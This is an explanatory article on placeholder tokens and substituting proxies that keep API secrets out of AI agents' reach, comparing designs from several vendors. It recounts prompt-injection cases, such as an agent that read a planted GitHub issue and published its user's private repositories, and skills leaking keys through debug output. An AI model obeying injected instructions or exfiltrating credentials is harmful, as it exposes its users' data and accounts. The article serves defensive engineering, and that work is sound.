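# Placeholder tokens that stand in for secrets given to AI agents

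## What a placeholder replaces and what it has to do

A placeholder token is a string that an AI agent holds in place of a secret. The secret is a value that grants access to whoever presents it or computes with it, such as a password, an access token or an API key (a long string that identifies a program to an online service). The placeholder itself grants no access, so a trusted program between the agent and the network, called the substituting proxy, replaces it with the secret in outgoing requests. Several vendors now ship this arrangement, but their placeholders differ. Some spell out the name of the secret, some imitate a real key, and some are the secret itself in encrypted form.

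### How a secret spreads once an agent can read it

An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can act as well as answer. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agent service, uses the common name for this program, the harness. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its input, such as a shell command. The harness carries out the call and returns the result as text. Instructions, tool calls and results accumulate in the context window, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. Because the window is limited in size, a harness may keep a full log of the session elsewhere, summarize older parts and let the model write notes to memory files.

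Keys often reach an agent through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program at start-up and that the program normally passes on to every other program it launches. A library for GitHub, for instance, may look for a variable named `GITHUB_TOKEN` and use its value. This convention suited ordinary software well enough, but an agent constantly launches other programs, and any of them can print all the variables it inherits.

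Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide what can follow into five stages:

1. **Introduction:** a reusable secret gets into a prompt, a source file or a tool's configuration.
2. **Propagation:** conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
3. **Trigger:** a malicious instruction, or plain model error, calls for its disclosure or misuse.
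4. **Execution:** the token authorises reads, writes, deletions or spending.
5. **Persistence:** someone replays the token elsewhere, outside the session it was meant for.

Secrets often reach an agent because the operator pastes them into the prompt. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, scanned 230,935 logged sessions of an agent framework for security work and found 1,059, or 0.46%, in which the operator had put at least one credential into the prompt. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times across three sessions. Each pasted credential went to the company serving the model, and the framework's log kept a copy. The share is small, but these operators were doing security work, and the count covers only what they typed or pasted. Secrets are also left on disk. The audit of a fleet of healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026) found them in shell start-up files,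 configuration files that any user could read, and the agents' own workspaces.

The best evidence on how credentials spread comes from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Chen and colleagues sampled 17,022 of them from one marketplace, ran the suspicious ones in containers holding mock keys, and confirmed that 520 leaked credentials, through 1,708 issues. Carelessness rather than malice caused 1,371 of these issues, and debug logging accounted for 1,007 of those (73.5%, or 59% of all issues). On a developer's own machine, a leftover `print` line writes to a terminal that only the developer sees. An agent framework captures the same output and adds it to the context window, where a request as simple as "show me the tokens in the output" can retrieve it.

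One skill in the sample, for Google Workspace, printed both of its login tokens this way. Such clients normally receive their tokens in Google's reply to a login. If this one did, a placeholder set at start-up would not have helped, because Google would have sent the real tokens afterwards.

A secret in an agent's context window can also end up in its output. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 572 strings shaped like API keys in public posts and comments by 101 agents. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026), citing the same research, reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of commits overall. GitGuardian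 sells secret detection, and neither figure shows that the agent rather than the human wrote the key into the file. The higher rate for Claude Code commits is still consistent with agents copying secrets from their context into code.

In an earlier version of its hosted service, Anthropic ran the code that its model Claude generated in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection, meaning an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, only had to get Claude to look at its own environment. Most of these secrets carry bearer authority, which means that anyone who holds the string can use it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) points out that such a secret works from any machine, for anything it permits, and lists cases of theft. In one from 2025, poisoned versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and the malicious code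 ran AI command-line tools already installed there to help find them.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a design can eliminate the first two stages by never letting a reusable secret into anything the model or its programs can see. With a placeholder, the value is still copied into debug output, logs and configuration files the model writes, but that value is now the placeholder instead of the secret. Much of the design question is therefore what kind of string is acceptable to leave in those places.

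### One request from start to finish

Suppose an agent running in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, has to list the open issues in a GitHub repository. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes most of the steps.

1. OpenShell starts the agent with `GITHUB_TOKEN` already set, but set to a placeholder. The real token stays outside the agent's reach.
2. The agent makes a tool call that runs a short script. A client library in the script reads the variable and puts its value into a header, one of the labelled lines at the top of a web request: `Authorization: Bearer <placeholder>`. Neither the script nor the library does anything unusual.
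3. The request sets off for `api.github.com` and arrives at the proxy. Web traffic normally travels encrypted, and a proxy that merely relays it cannot see the header, let alone change it. The operator therefore installs the proxy's own certificate in the agent's environment beforehand, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains in some detail. The proxy can then decrypt the request, alter it and encrypt it again.
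4. The proxy checks the destination. Network policy has to allow this program to contact this host, and the credential's own settings have to include the host, port and path.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated call and answers it.

If the agent sends the same placeholder to `uploads.example.com`, the proxy rejects the request with an error at step 4, even if network policy allows the connection, because the settings do not tie the GitHub token to that host. It also rejects requests with placeholders that it does not recognise or that have expired. Rejecting a request when its placeholder cannot be resolved properly is called failing closed.

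The proxy in Varlock's *Credential proxy*, part of a tool for managing configuration and secrets, verifies the receiving server's identity before replacing the placeholder with the secret, then tries to remove the secret from the response in case the server echoes it. Some requests bypass the proxy. Anthropic notes that the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript, ignores the standard proxy settings unless configured to use them. If the sandbox allows a direct connection, the real service then receives the placeholder instead of the secret.

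### Four parties, four tests

The client library reads the placeholder before the proxy does. Some libraries require only a non-empty value, and Docker's *Credentials* gives this as the reason its sandboxes set the variable to `proxy-managed`. Others run a client-side format check on the key before they send anything. Slack's libraries, for example, reject a bot token that does not begin with `xoxb-`. If this check fails, the library sends no request, so the proxy cannot swap in the real secret.

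The language model may also see the placeholder when it prints its environment, investigates a failed request or writes a configuration file. If the model has to reproduce the placeholder, it must copy every character correctly. It also helps if the placeholder does not look like a mistake, since an agent that mistakes it for a broken key may try to fix it. *Compatibility* means that both the software and the model can handle the placeholder as they would a real key.

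The proxy has to find the placeholder in the request and identify which secret it stands for. It can replace the wrong text if a placeholder equals, or is contained in, another placeholder, ordinary text or a real key. This is called a *collision*, and a good placeholder makes it practically impossible. For example, if two placeholders are `key-1` and `key-10`, a proxy that does a plain search and replace for `key-1` will also match the start of `key-10`, and send the wrong secret with a stray zero on the end.

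The remaining group is outsiders, meaning anyone who was never meant to have the placeholder, such as the reader of a leaked log, another program on the same machine, or the owner of a website to which the agent posted its settings. An outsider who has never seen the placeholder should not be able to come up with one that the proxy accepts. How easily they could do so is the placeholder's *guessability*. An outsider who has a copy but cannot reach the proxy should be able to do nothing with it, which is *harmlessness outside the proxy*. This last test also covers accidents like the Node.js request above.

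A placeholder that does well on one requirement can do worse on another. A long random string is hard to guess but tedious to copy. A close imitation of a real key passes the library's checks but may later alarm someone who finds it in a log.

### The three forms

An opaque reference is a placeholder that the proxy can interpret but the service cannot. OpenShell's `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` is a named reference, which contains the name of the secret it stands for. Other designs use a random handle, which the proxy looks up in a table, or a sentinel, which is the same string for every secret and only fills the secret's place.

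A format-preserving surrogate is a fake value with the prefix, length and alphabet of a real key. Varlock's example for the payment service Stripe is `sk_test_00000000000000000000000000`. The realistic format is for the client, since Stripe's library checks the format of a key before using it. The proxy treats the surrogate much as it would a handle, as a string to recognise and swap.

An agent given a sealed secret holds the real value, usually together with rules for its use, encrypted so that only the proxy can decrypt it. The hosting company Fly.io built its Tokenizer this way, as its engineers describe in *Tokenized Tokens*. A sealed secret looks like random characters (an invented sample would begin `pL0vXk3R9uJm` and run on for a couple of hundred characters), but the proxy needs no table of secrets, only its private key.

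### Naming a secret and being allowed to use it

A placeholder can identify which secret the proxy should use, and it can also prove that the sender is allowed to use it. These two functions are easy to confuse. A cloakroom ticket does both, since its number identifies the coat and the attendant requires no proof beyond the ticket itself.

OpenShell's placeholder only names the secret, and the checks on program and destination in step 4 determine whether it may be used. Anyone could guess `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`, but it would gain them little, because the request would still have to come from an allowed program in that sandbox and go to a host tied to that credential. Docker's sentinel neither names the secret nor grants permission. The proxy described in Docker's *Manage credentials* selects the credential by destination and overwrites the header regardless of its contents.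 In Anthropic's hosted service, the proxy receives a token tied to the session, which identifies the requester, and fetches the matching credential itself.

If a proxy accepts a random placeholder from any sender, the placeholder is itself a bearer credential for the proxy, though not for the service. Anyone who can reach the proxy can then use a copy found in a log. A sealed secret can instead require the caller to present something else as well. The sample in Tokenizer's documentation on pkg.go.dev (2023) seals a Stripe token together with a digest, or fingerprint, of a password. The sealed string identifies the token and sets the condition for its use, but the caller must supply the password separately.

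### What no placeholder prevents

A placeholder does not stop an agent from misusing the access it has. According to *Caging the Agents*, an attacker who takes over an agent behind a proxy gets the proxy interface, not the raw credentials. The attacker cannot take the key, but can still send requests through the proxy, which will keep signing them for as long as the agent runs.

Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. They scored eight threats before and after adding such a system, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. In their judgement, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with more privileges than the task needs falls only from 20 to 15. They also hold that keeping the secret away from the agent does not by itself deal with execution and persistence, the last two stages of their chain.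 This is plainly right for execution but seems slightly too pessimistic for persistence, since their own score for the replay of long-lived tokens drops from 20 to 8.

In a 2025 case that Ganesan describes, someone planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, went through its user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. A placeholder would not have prevented this, because the agent was using GitHub, where the proxy is supposed to supply the token. Ganesan attributes the leak to one token that covered every repository the user could reach.

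## Opaque references: names, random handles and fixed strings

How the proxy finds the secret behind an opaque reference depends on the type of reference. It reads the secret's name from a named reference and looks up a random handle in a table. If the reference is a fixed string, the proxy ignores it and chooses the secret based on the request's destination.

### Named references

OpenShell's placeholder has the form `openshell:resolve:env:KEY`, where `KEY` is the environment variable that would ordinarily hold the secret. The proxy recognises the fixed part and looks up the rest by name among the credentials attached to that sandbox. It needs no separate table because the credential store already stores secrets by name. Using names also lets anyone write the placeholder by hand. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for running agents inside OpenShell, writes one when it connects an agent to an outside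 tool server. NVIDIA's *Set Up MCP Servers* shows the result in the agent's configuration file: `Authorization: Bearer openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_MCP_TOKEN`.

Names must be unique within a sandbox, and some are unsafe because they also serve as environment variable names. For example, NemoClaw refuses `NODE_OPTIONS` because OpenShell would set that variable to the placeholder for new programs in the sandbox, and Node.js would try to read the placeholder as start-up options.

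According to microsandbox's *Secrets*, the tool's default placeholder is `$MSB_` followed by the variable name. This is short and readable, but the dollar sign is an odd choice. If an agent copies `$MSB_GITHUB_TOKEN` into a shell command inside double quotes, the shell treats it as a variable and, because no variable has that name, substitutes an empty string.

### Random handles

In the source code of zerobox, a sandboxing tool, each table entry holds the secret's name, its placeholder, its real value and the hosts that may receive it. The placeholder is `ZEROBOX_SECRET_` followed by 32 random bytes written as 64 hexadecimal characters. According to a comment in the code, this string is deliberately not derived from the secret. If it were a hash (a fingerprint computed from the value), someone who found it could hash likely values on their own machine until one matched. This could work against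 a password that a person chose, though hardly against a long random API key.

Other products build their handles similarly. Gondolin's *Secrets Handling* gives the form `GONDOLIN_SECRET_<random>`, Novita AI uses `novita_secret_<random_hex>`, and Deno puts a long hexadecimal string after `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_`. The prefix identifies the product that made the string but not the secret behind it. All of these systems also limit where a handle works. Gondolin blocks a request that carries a handle to a host not on that secret's allowlist. Deno's list is especially important because, according to Deno's documentation, code in its sandbox can contact any host on the internet by default.

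A handle can also expire. sproxy, an open-source proxy for coding agents, sets `GITHUB_API_KEY` to `sproxy_v1_` plus a random part that is different in every session, and this handle stops working when the session ends. Copies in old logs are then useless, but the handle also fails in any configuration file the agent saved for later sessions. For text that has to outlast a session, sproxy also has readable placeholders such as `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}`.

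### Sentinels, and Docker's two models

Docker's sandboxes use the sentinel `proxy-managed` for "stored secrets", which an operator saves under the name of a service. Each service's settings determine which hosts receive the secret and in which header. The built-in `github` service covers six hosts, including `api.github.com` and `gist.github.com`. For other services, a kit (a package that adds an agent or service to the sandbox) must supply the host, the header and a format such as `Bearer %s`, where the secret replaces `%s`.

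A system can also work without a sentinel. In the design Cloudflare (2026) describes, a small program outside the sandbox adds the authentication header to every request for a given host, and the sandbox holds no placeholder. OpenShell does something similar for calls to language models. Its `inference.local` address, according to NVIDIA, strips any credential the sandbox sent and adds the configured one.

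Docker's other model, the custom secret, is still experimental. The operator specifies one or more hosts and an environment variable, Docker generates a random handle such as `sbx-cs-<rand>`, and the proxy replaces that handle with the real secret in certain headers. Docker recommends stored secrets wherever possible, and custom secrets where the service model does not fit or the agent checks the key's format. For agents that check the format, Docker's *sbx secret set-custom* documents a template option that turns `sk-{rand}` into a random string starting with `sk-`.

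One sandbox can use both models for the same GitHub account. The built-in service does not cover `npm.pkg.github.com`, where GitHub hosts JavaScript packages, so Docker tells the operator to add a custom secret for that host. The package manager npm then sends the random handle, which the proxy replaces with the token, while ordinary GitHub API calls still use `proxy-managed`.

You can't tell which kind a string is from its appearance alone. When an operator creates a custom secret for Docker's cloud sandboxes, the proxy sets the header on every request to the chosen host instead of replacing the placeholder. A string beginning with `sbx-cs-` would then function as a sentinel.

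### What happens when the secret changes

Operators replace, or rotate, secrets on a schedule or after a leak. With a sentinel, nothing inside the sandbox has to change when they do. Cloudflare's version uses the new value from the next request. Docker also applies a changed stored secret to running sandboxes without a restart. But if the operator has Docker get the secret by running a command such as `gh auth token`, Docker keeps the output for 55 minutes by default. If someone replaces the token just after Docker fetches it, the old one could stay in use for most of an hour, unless the operator shortens the interval or has Docker run the command every time.

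A random handle can also stay the same when its secret is rotated, because only the value beside it in the table changes. When a custom secret comes from a command, Docker by default fetches the value again for each use and keeps the same handle. In sproxy, the handle changes every session, whether or not the secret does.

Named references are often the easiest to keep. In *I tried to have NemoHermes read a private repository*, Morishige (2026) recreated a GitHub credential under the same name and got an identical placeholder, so he deleted nothing in the agent's configuration. But OpenShell can also put a revision number in the name. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* gives the form `openshell:resolve:env:v<revision>_TAVILY_API_KEY` for the search service Tavily, and warns against copying it into saved files, where it would go stale. Programs that are already running have a related problem because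 they keep the environment they started with. According to NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, a running sandbox retains earlier generations of a credential but rejects a placeholder once its generation has expired.

Morishige copied his placeholder into a saved file to get it past a filter that strips credentials from the agent's tools. The placeholder had what looked like an internal ID in front of `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The copy worked, and the string stayed the same in his test, but if that ID is a revision ID, the copy would stop working after a later rotation.

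A stable placeholder does not always make a credential easy to rotate. NVIDIA says credential changes reach running OpenShell sandboxes within about five seconds. But its *Credential Rotation* tells NemoClaw users to rebuild the sandbox for a new Slack token and to recreate it for a new Tavily key, because other settings for those services take effect only at start-up.

### The placeholder as a position marker

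Most services read the key from a header, but some read it from the URL's query string (the part after the question mark), the path or the body of the request. A service's client library already puts the key in the right place, and it does the same with a placeholder. The proxy can then replace the placeholder wherever it appears, without settings that describe the service's authentication.

The agent Hermes sends its Tavily key in the `api_key` field of the request body. An OpenShell policy turns on body replacement for that service, so the proxy swaps the placeholder for the real key. OpenShell also replaces placeholders in URL paths such as `/bot<placeholder>/sendMessage`, but there it has to detect where the placeholder's name ends.

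A sentinel doesn't mark where the secret belongs in the request if the proxy simply writes a preset header. A connector identifier doesn't mark the position either, because it is a label that agent code uses to name a configured connection, and the code holds no string to put in the request. In both cases, the position has to come from configuration, which can be wrong. The clearest example comes from the experiments that Kenney and colleagues ran on Corvic's vault in September 2026.

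The vault gives agent code a list of connector identifiers and adds each credential as a header on requests to that connector's host. The researchers ran two experiments in Corvic's sandboxed Python environment, one with only a GitHub connector and the other with only a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand.

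In the GitHub experiment, code that contained no credential asked GitHub who was logged in and received an authenticated answer. The request, as the code had prepared it, had no `Authorization` header, so something outside the process must have added it. Across the two experiments the researchers also searched for the credential and tried to make the vault send it elsewhere:

- None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed.
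- Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential.
- OpenAI's API replied that the request had no authentication, even with the GitHub connector attached.
- Requests for cloud credentials from the Google and Amazon metadata addresses timed out after six seconds.

Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from whether a connector worked. All 16 probes they scored for security had the expected outcome, even though the FRED connector failed. The vault's settings mapped the key to an `Authorization` header, but FRED required it as a query parameter and returned a message that the `api_key` variable was not set.

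The failure also weakens part of the security evidence. FRED would have given the same reply if the vault had attached no credential, so the FRED experiment did not establish that there was a live credential to leak. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because the credential worked there. But the researchers were testing their employer's product, in their own account, with one working connector. They did not test redirects, for instance, where a permitted host sends the request on to another host.

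FRED's client could have put a placeholder where FRED expects the key, but only some proxies would have replaced it there. Daytona, another sandbox provider, says its secrets cannot be used to authenticate to a service that accepts them only in the body or query string.

| System | Headers | Query string | Request body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Yes | Yes | If enabled |
| Gondolin | Yes | If enabled | No |
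| Docker custom secrets (local) | Only those chosen for the secret | No | No |
| Daytona | Yes | No | No |
| Novita AI | Yes | No | No |

So the FRED call would have worked in OpenShell, and in Gondolin with an option switched on. Docker used to be more permissive. According to its earlier description of custom secrets, the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in traffic to the chosen host, including the body. The narrower rule reduces compatibility somewhat, but an agent can put a placeholder anywhere, including places where a secret doesn't belong.

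Sometimes the client changes the placeholder before sending it, which leaves no position to mark. In Basic authentication, an old login scheme, the client joins the user name and password and encodes the result in base64, so a search for the original string finds nothing. OpenShell, Gondolin and Daytona decode the login header, replace the placeholder and, where necessary, encode the result again. The agent system dvergr avoids the problem by having the agent use a single credential that is already encoded, according to its documentation on cljdoc.

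Placeholders are harder to use with PostgreSQL databases. With the SCRAM login method, the client sends a proof computed from the password instead of the password itself, and a proof computed from a placeholder is invalid. sproxy therefore runs its own local database endpoint. The agent logs in there with a session token, and sproxy opens the real connection with the real password.

### Two GitHub tokens for one host

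Suppose an agent has two GitHub tokens for `api.github.com`. One can read all of a company's repositories, and the other can write only to the documentation repository. The operator stores them as `GITHUB_READ_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_WRITE_TOKEN`.

If both variables hold `proxy-managed`, a script that uses the read token and a script that uses the write token send the same header, `Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed`, to the same host. The proxy uses its one GitHub credential for that sandbox in both cases. If that credential is the read token, the agent cannot open a pull request, and if it is the write token, the agent cannot read the other private repositories. A single token that can do everything would fix this but bring back the risk behind the 2025 GitHub leak described by Ganesan, which was possible because a token reached every repository.

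Random handles let a script select a token by selecting a variable. The two variables hold different strings, say `sbx-cs-7f3a` and `sbx-cs-c91e` (shortened here), and each string has its own row in the table. Named references also work if the names differ. OpenShell rejects two providers in one sandbox that both expose `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and NVIDIA recommends more specific names.

An operator who prefers sentinels can separate the tokens by sender. Docker can limit a stored secret to one sandbox, and Cloudflare's program can look up the credential by the ID of the container that sent the request. The reading agent and the writing agent then run in separate sandboxes, each with its own token. This is more work but safer against prompt injection, because an injected prompt could get an agent that holds both handles to use the write token, while an agent in the read-only sandbox has no string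 that would get it write access.

### Readable names or random strings

Readable names make faults easier to trace. Someone who finds `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` in an error message can see that the proxy did not replace it and which credential to check. With a random handle, the operator can see only that some replacement failed and has to look up the credential in the table. With either kind, a script can warn when a token doesn't look like a placeholder. Morishige's script prints a warning if the token does not begin with `openshell:resolve:env:`, since it might then be a real token.

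The same readability lets an outsider see which services the agent uses. An attacker who reads a leaked file with names for Slack, Stripe and a production database has a fair idea of what they could try to make the agent do. Random handles hide the services only when they appear alone, as in a logged header. A program that prints its environment prints `SLACK_BOT_TOKEN=` in front of the handle, and a configuration file usually has the service's address a line or two away.

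NVIDIA seems to take the risk seriously enough to give up some of the benefit of readable names. When NVIDIA's proxy rejects a placeholder because the destination does not match, it records a security finding but omits both the placeholder and the variable's name. The name therefore can't help an operator reading that log, though the agent's own logs may still contain it.

In most single-operator setups, names reveal little, and being able to debug a failed request quickly matters more. Random handles make more sense where strangers may read the agent's output or where the names themselves are confidential, such as those of a firm's clients. Neither helps with a client library that requires a key in a particular format.

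## Surrogates shaped like real keys

A format-preserving surrogate must resemble a real key closely enough to pass the checks the client runs before it sends a request. Many clients check much less than vendors' documentation suggests.

### What clients check

The loosest client-side format check only requires a key to be present. Aembit, whose proxy supplies credentials to software, gives `ValueError: client_secret is required` as the typical error in *Client library patterns for Agent Proxy*. It tells developers that any non-empty string that passes the library's validation will do, such as `dummy-value-12345`. OpenAI's Python library works this way. People who run models on their own machines with Ollama often use this library to reach them, and give it the key `ollama`.

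Some libraries are stricter:

| What the client tests | Library | Requirement | Does `openshell:resolve:env:KEY` pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | OpenAI's Python library | A key is set | Yes |
| Prefix | Twilio's Node.js library | The account ID begins with `AC` | No |
| Alphabet and layout | aiogram, for Telegram bots in Python | Digits, a colon, then more characters, with no spaces | No |
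| Length | Fernet, an encryption tool in Python's `cryptography` package | 32 bytes in URL-safe base64 | No |
| Internal structure | PyJWT, which decodes JSON Web Tokens | Three parts separated by dots | No |

Twilio's account ID is not enough to log in by itself, but an operator may hide it along with the rest of the login. The Twilio example in Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* marks the ID as sensitive, so the agent gets a placeholder for it. Twilio's library stops with the error `accountSid must start with AC` unless that placeholder begins with `AC`.

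Vendors' examples of strict clients are less reliable. Varlock says the OpenAI and Stripe clients may require keys starting with `sk-` or `sk_`. OpenAI's Python library evidently has no such requirement, since it accepts `ollama` as a key. Stripe's PHP library rejects keys that are empty or contain whitespace, but an ordinary random handle passes both checks. NVIDIA's developers have also named Amazon's libraries as strict, but programmers who test against LocalStack, a local imitation of Amazon's cloud, routinely give Amazon's Python library `test` as both key ID and secret. Other versions, or libraries in other languages, may be stricter.

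The check can also be in the agent program rather than in a library, and Docker offers its custom secrets partly for such agents.

### The Slack token in OpenShell

The usual explanation for why placeholders need a realistic shape has weaker evidence behind it than first appears. It holds that Slack's libraries reject any bot token without the prefix `xoxb-`, and it comes largely from a fault in NemoClaw.

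NemoClaw can connect OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people talk to through chat services, to Slack. This requires two tokens. The bot token, which according to Slack begins with `xoxb-`, is for ordinary API calls. The app-level token begins with `xapp-` and opens Socket Mode, a lasting connection over which Slack delivers messages.

By April 2026, NVIDIA's testers had found that OpenClaw never connected to Slack. NVIDIA's *Slack channel silently skipped* reports that Telegram worked, but the log contained no line from the Slack channel. According to the testers, Slack's library checked the token's format and rejected `openshell:resolve:env:SLACK_BOT_TOKEN` before making any request, because it expected a token beginning with `xoxb-`. Issue 894 in OpenShell's public repository, from the same month, adopted this explanation and described Slack as the first confirmed case of a general problem.

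Slack's own material doesn't support it. *Class: WebClient*, Slack's reference page for the library's main component, describes the token as optional and says it "usually" starts with `xoxp` or `xoxb`. In *Add better support for App Level Tokens*, a discussion among the library's developers, one who posts as seratch noted that the client still tries to use an app-level token when given one instead of a bot token. He advised against inspecting prefixes at all, because Slack had changed the prefixes of other identifiers before.

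An earlier OpenShell report, drew's *feat: Rewrite secret placeholders in L7 request bodies*, contradicts the explanation more directly. It describes OpenClaw crashing at start-up with the error `invalid_auth` after the library sent a request with the placeholder in its body. OpenShell replaced placeholders only in headers at the time, so Slack's server received the placeholder and refused it. Issue 894 also lists `invalid_auth` among its symptoms, which fits a refusal by the server better than a local check.

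A missing token may explain the remaining, silent failure, in which no Slack activity was visible. At one point NemoClaw's set-up code didn't mention the app-level token, and OpenClaw's status command listed the Slack channel as "not configured". A channel that lacks one of its two tokens would also send nothing. OpenClaw might still have its own prefix test, which the testers could have checked by setting the variable to a made-up token beginning with `xoxb-` and watching for a request, but their report doesn't mention trying this.

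Proposed remedies soon followed. On 27 April, laitingsheng (2026), an NVIDIA developer, submitted *feat(provider): per-credential custom placeholders and passthrough opt-in* as pull request 984, a proposed change to OpenShell's code that would give operators two new options for each credential. With a custom placeholder, the operator would choose the string, OpenShell would put it in the environment variable, and the proxy would swap it for the secret wherever it found an exact match in a header or query parameter. With passthrough, the agent would get the real secret.

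Custom placeholders would not have worked in URL paths. OpenShell finds the end of a placeholder in a path by assuming that it ends with an environment variable's name, and a surrogate doesn't contain one. The draft didn't provide for replacing surrogates in request bodies either, where drew had seen Slack's token. So a surrogate could have passed any prefix test and still failed at Slack's server.

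On 1 May the author rewrote the pull request and dropped custom placeholders. In *feat(provider): selective credential passthrough*, laitingsheng (2026) called them "deliberately deferred", arguing that passthrough alone covers all three kinds of failure: format checks, secrets that the client computes with, and connections whose contents the proxy cannot rewrite. Passthrough does cover all three, but only because it gives the agent the real secret, which avoids any problem a placeholder can cause. For format checks, this gives up protection that a surrogate would have kept. laitingsheng later resubmitted the proposal as pull request 1355, which was still open in mid-May.

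Another NVIDIA developer, ericksoa (2026), avoided passthrough in *fix(sandbox): rewrite messaging credential placeholders* by extending replacement to request bodies and to text messages on WebSockets, the persistent connections that Socket Mode uses. The same change added an alias for the named reference, with the form `provider-OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-API_TOKEN`. The prefix can imitate a real key's, so a Slack bot token could become `xoxb-OPENSHELL-RESOLVE-ENV-SLACK_BOT_TOKEN`. That would pass a check of the token's prefix, but not of its full layout.

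OpenShell now works this way. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lists the aliases beside the original form, and the operator can choose, for each destination, to have placeholders replaced in request bodies and WebSocket messages. By June, NVIDIA's *What's the best way to let an operator chat* (2026) described a Slack set-up that collects both tokens and gives OpenClaw placeholders for them. If drew's diagnosis was right, replacing placeholders in request bodies mattered at least as much to the Slack set-up as the new prefix.

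### Building a surrogate

A tool can construct a surrogate in five steps:

1. **Choose the format class.** This is a rule such as "`sk-` followed by 48 letters and digits". It can come from the service's documentation, an example the operator supplies or a type declared in a configuration file.
2. **Keep the fixed parts.** These are the prefix, any separators, and any field that the client will read.
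3. **Sample the rest at random.** Each character comes from the alphabet allowed at that position, and none comes from the real secret.
4. **Check uniqueness.** If the result equals, contains or is contained in another placeholder or a stored secret, the tool discards it and repeats step 3.
5. **Register the pair.** The proxy stores the surrogate beside the real secret and its permitted hosts, and only then does the agent start with the surrogate in its environment.

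Take a Slack bot token. The sample in SailPoint's *Slack Bot Token* consists of `xoxb-`, two 13-digit numbers and 16 letters, with hyphens between them. A surrogate on this pattern might be:

`xoxb-4815027736904-9350261847725-qTzWmRbXvKdHsYLe`

Of its 49 characters, seven are fixed (the five in the prefix and two more hyphens). The other 42 are random. If the letters can be upper or lower case, the number of possible surrogates is

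10^26 × 52^16 ≈ 3 × 10^53,

or about 178 bits of randomness. If the client used the two numbers for something and they had to stay fixed, the 16 letters would still give about 3 × 10^27 possibilities, or 91 bits. Even then, a tool that generated a million surrogates would have less than one chance in 10^15 of producing the same one twice. The imitation therefore costs very little here. A short key with a long prefix would leave less room.

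However, Slack guarantees only the prefix in its documentation, and SailPoint's sample is an illustration rather than a specification. If the client checks only for `xoxb-`, a template in the style of Docker's `sk-{rand}` is enough and relies on fewer assumptions.

If the operator sets a placeholder explicitly, Varlock uses it. Otherwise, Varlock derives one from the type that the operator declared for the variable. For example, the type `string(startsWith=sk-, isLength=20)` gives a string that begins with `sk-` and has 17 more characters. A URL type gives a URL ending in `.invalid`, a domain that no real site can use, and email addresses and UUIDs have similar rules. If it can do neither, Varlock uses a generic string that begins with `vlk_placeholder_` and the variable's name. It warns the operator if the proxy will send that variable's secret, because a strict client could reject the generic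 string.

A weakness of the explicit option is that operators tend to type something simple. Varlock's example, `sk_test_` followed by 26 zeros, has no random characters, and an operator with two Stripe accounts could easily paste it twice. Varlock promises that every placeholder is unique, so it presumably rejects the second copy, but a tool that skipped step 4 couldn't tell the two accounts apart.

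fnox's *Credential proxy* describes a simpler scheme. fnox, another tool that runs an agent behind a local proxy, generates a new placeholder for each session. If a library checks the format, the operator can add a line such as `placeholder = "ghp_000…"` to the rule for that secret, with `ghp_` being the start of a GitHub token. Aembit leaves the choice entirely to the developer. Varlock's approach is the most useful of the three when an operator has many keys, because the declared types give most of them a suitable shape without anyone having to discover a failure first.

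An operator can check whether a client needs a surrogate by running it once and reading the proxy's log. fnox records which secrets it put into each request. If a request appears without the secret, the client got past its own checks and the secret is missing for another reason, perhaps because the client put the placeholder in a header that the rule doesn't cover. If no request appears, a format check may have stopped the client, but according to fnox's documentation, the client may instead have bypassed the proxy or refused its certificate, or logging may be off. NVIDIA's testers had much the same problem with Slack, where they couldn't tell from an empty log why nothing had happened.

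### Tokens that the client reads

Some clients check a token's shape and also use information inside it. Such a token is usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), which has a header, a payload and a signature, separated by dots. The header and payload are JSON encoded in base64, so anyone can read them. The payload contains claims, such as the user's account, the permissions granted and an expiry date.

Three random strings joined by dots pass a test that only counts the parts, but fail when the client decodes them. The tool has to write a valid header and payload, choosing what each claim contains, and put random characters only in the signature.

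If a surrogate copies the real token's expiry date, it will appear to expire even when the proxy has renewed the real token. Suppose the real token lasts an hour and the proxy renews it after 55 minutes. The agent's copy of the surrogate doesn't change, so at the end of the hour the client treats it as expired and tries to log in again. Setting the surrogate's expiry date far in the future avoids this and leaves renewal to the proxy. But a client that relies on the date, for instance to schedule long jobs, will then be using a false one.

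The identity claims in a surrogate can contain a real or an invented account name. A real name lets the agent see whose account it is using, which is often harmless. An invented name keeps that private but breaks clients that build web addresses from the name or compare it with a file's owner.

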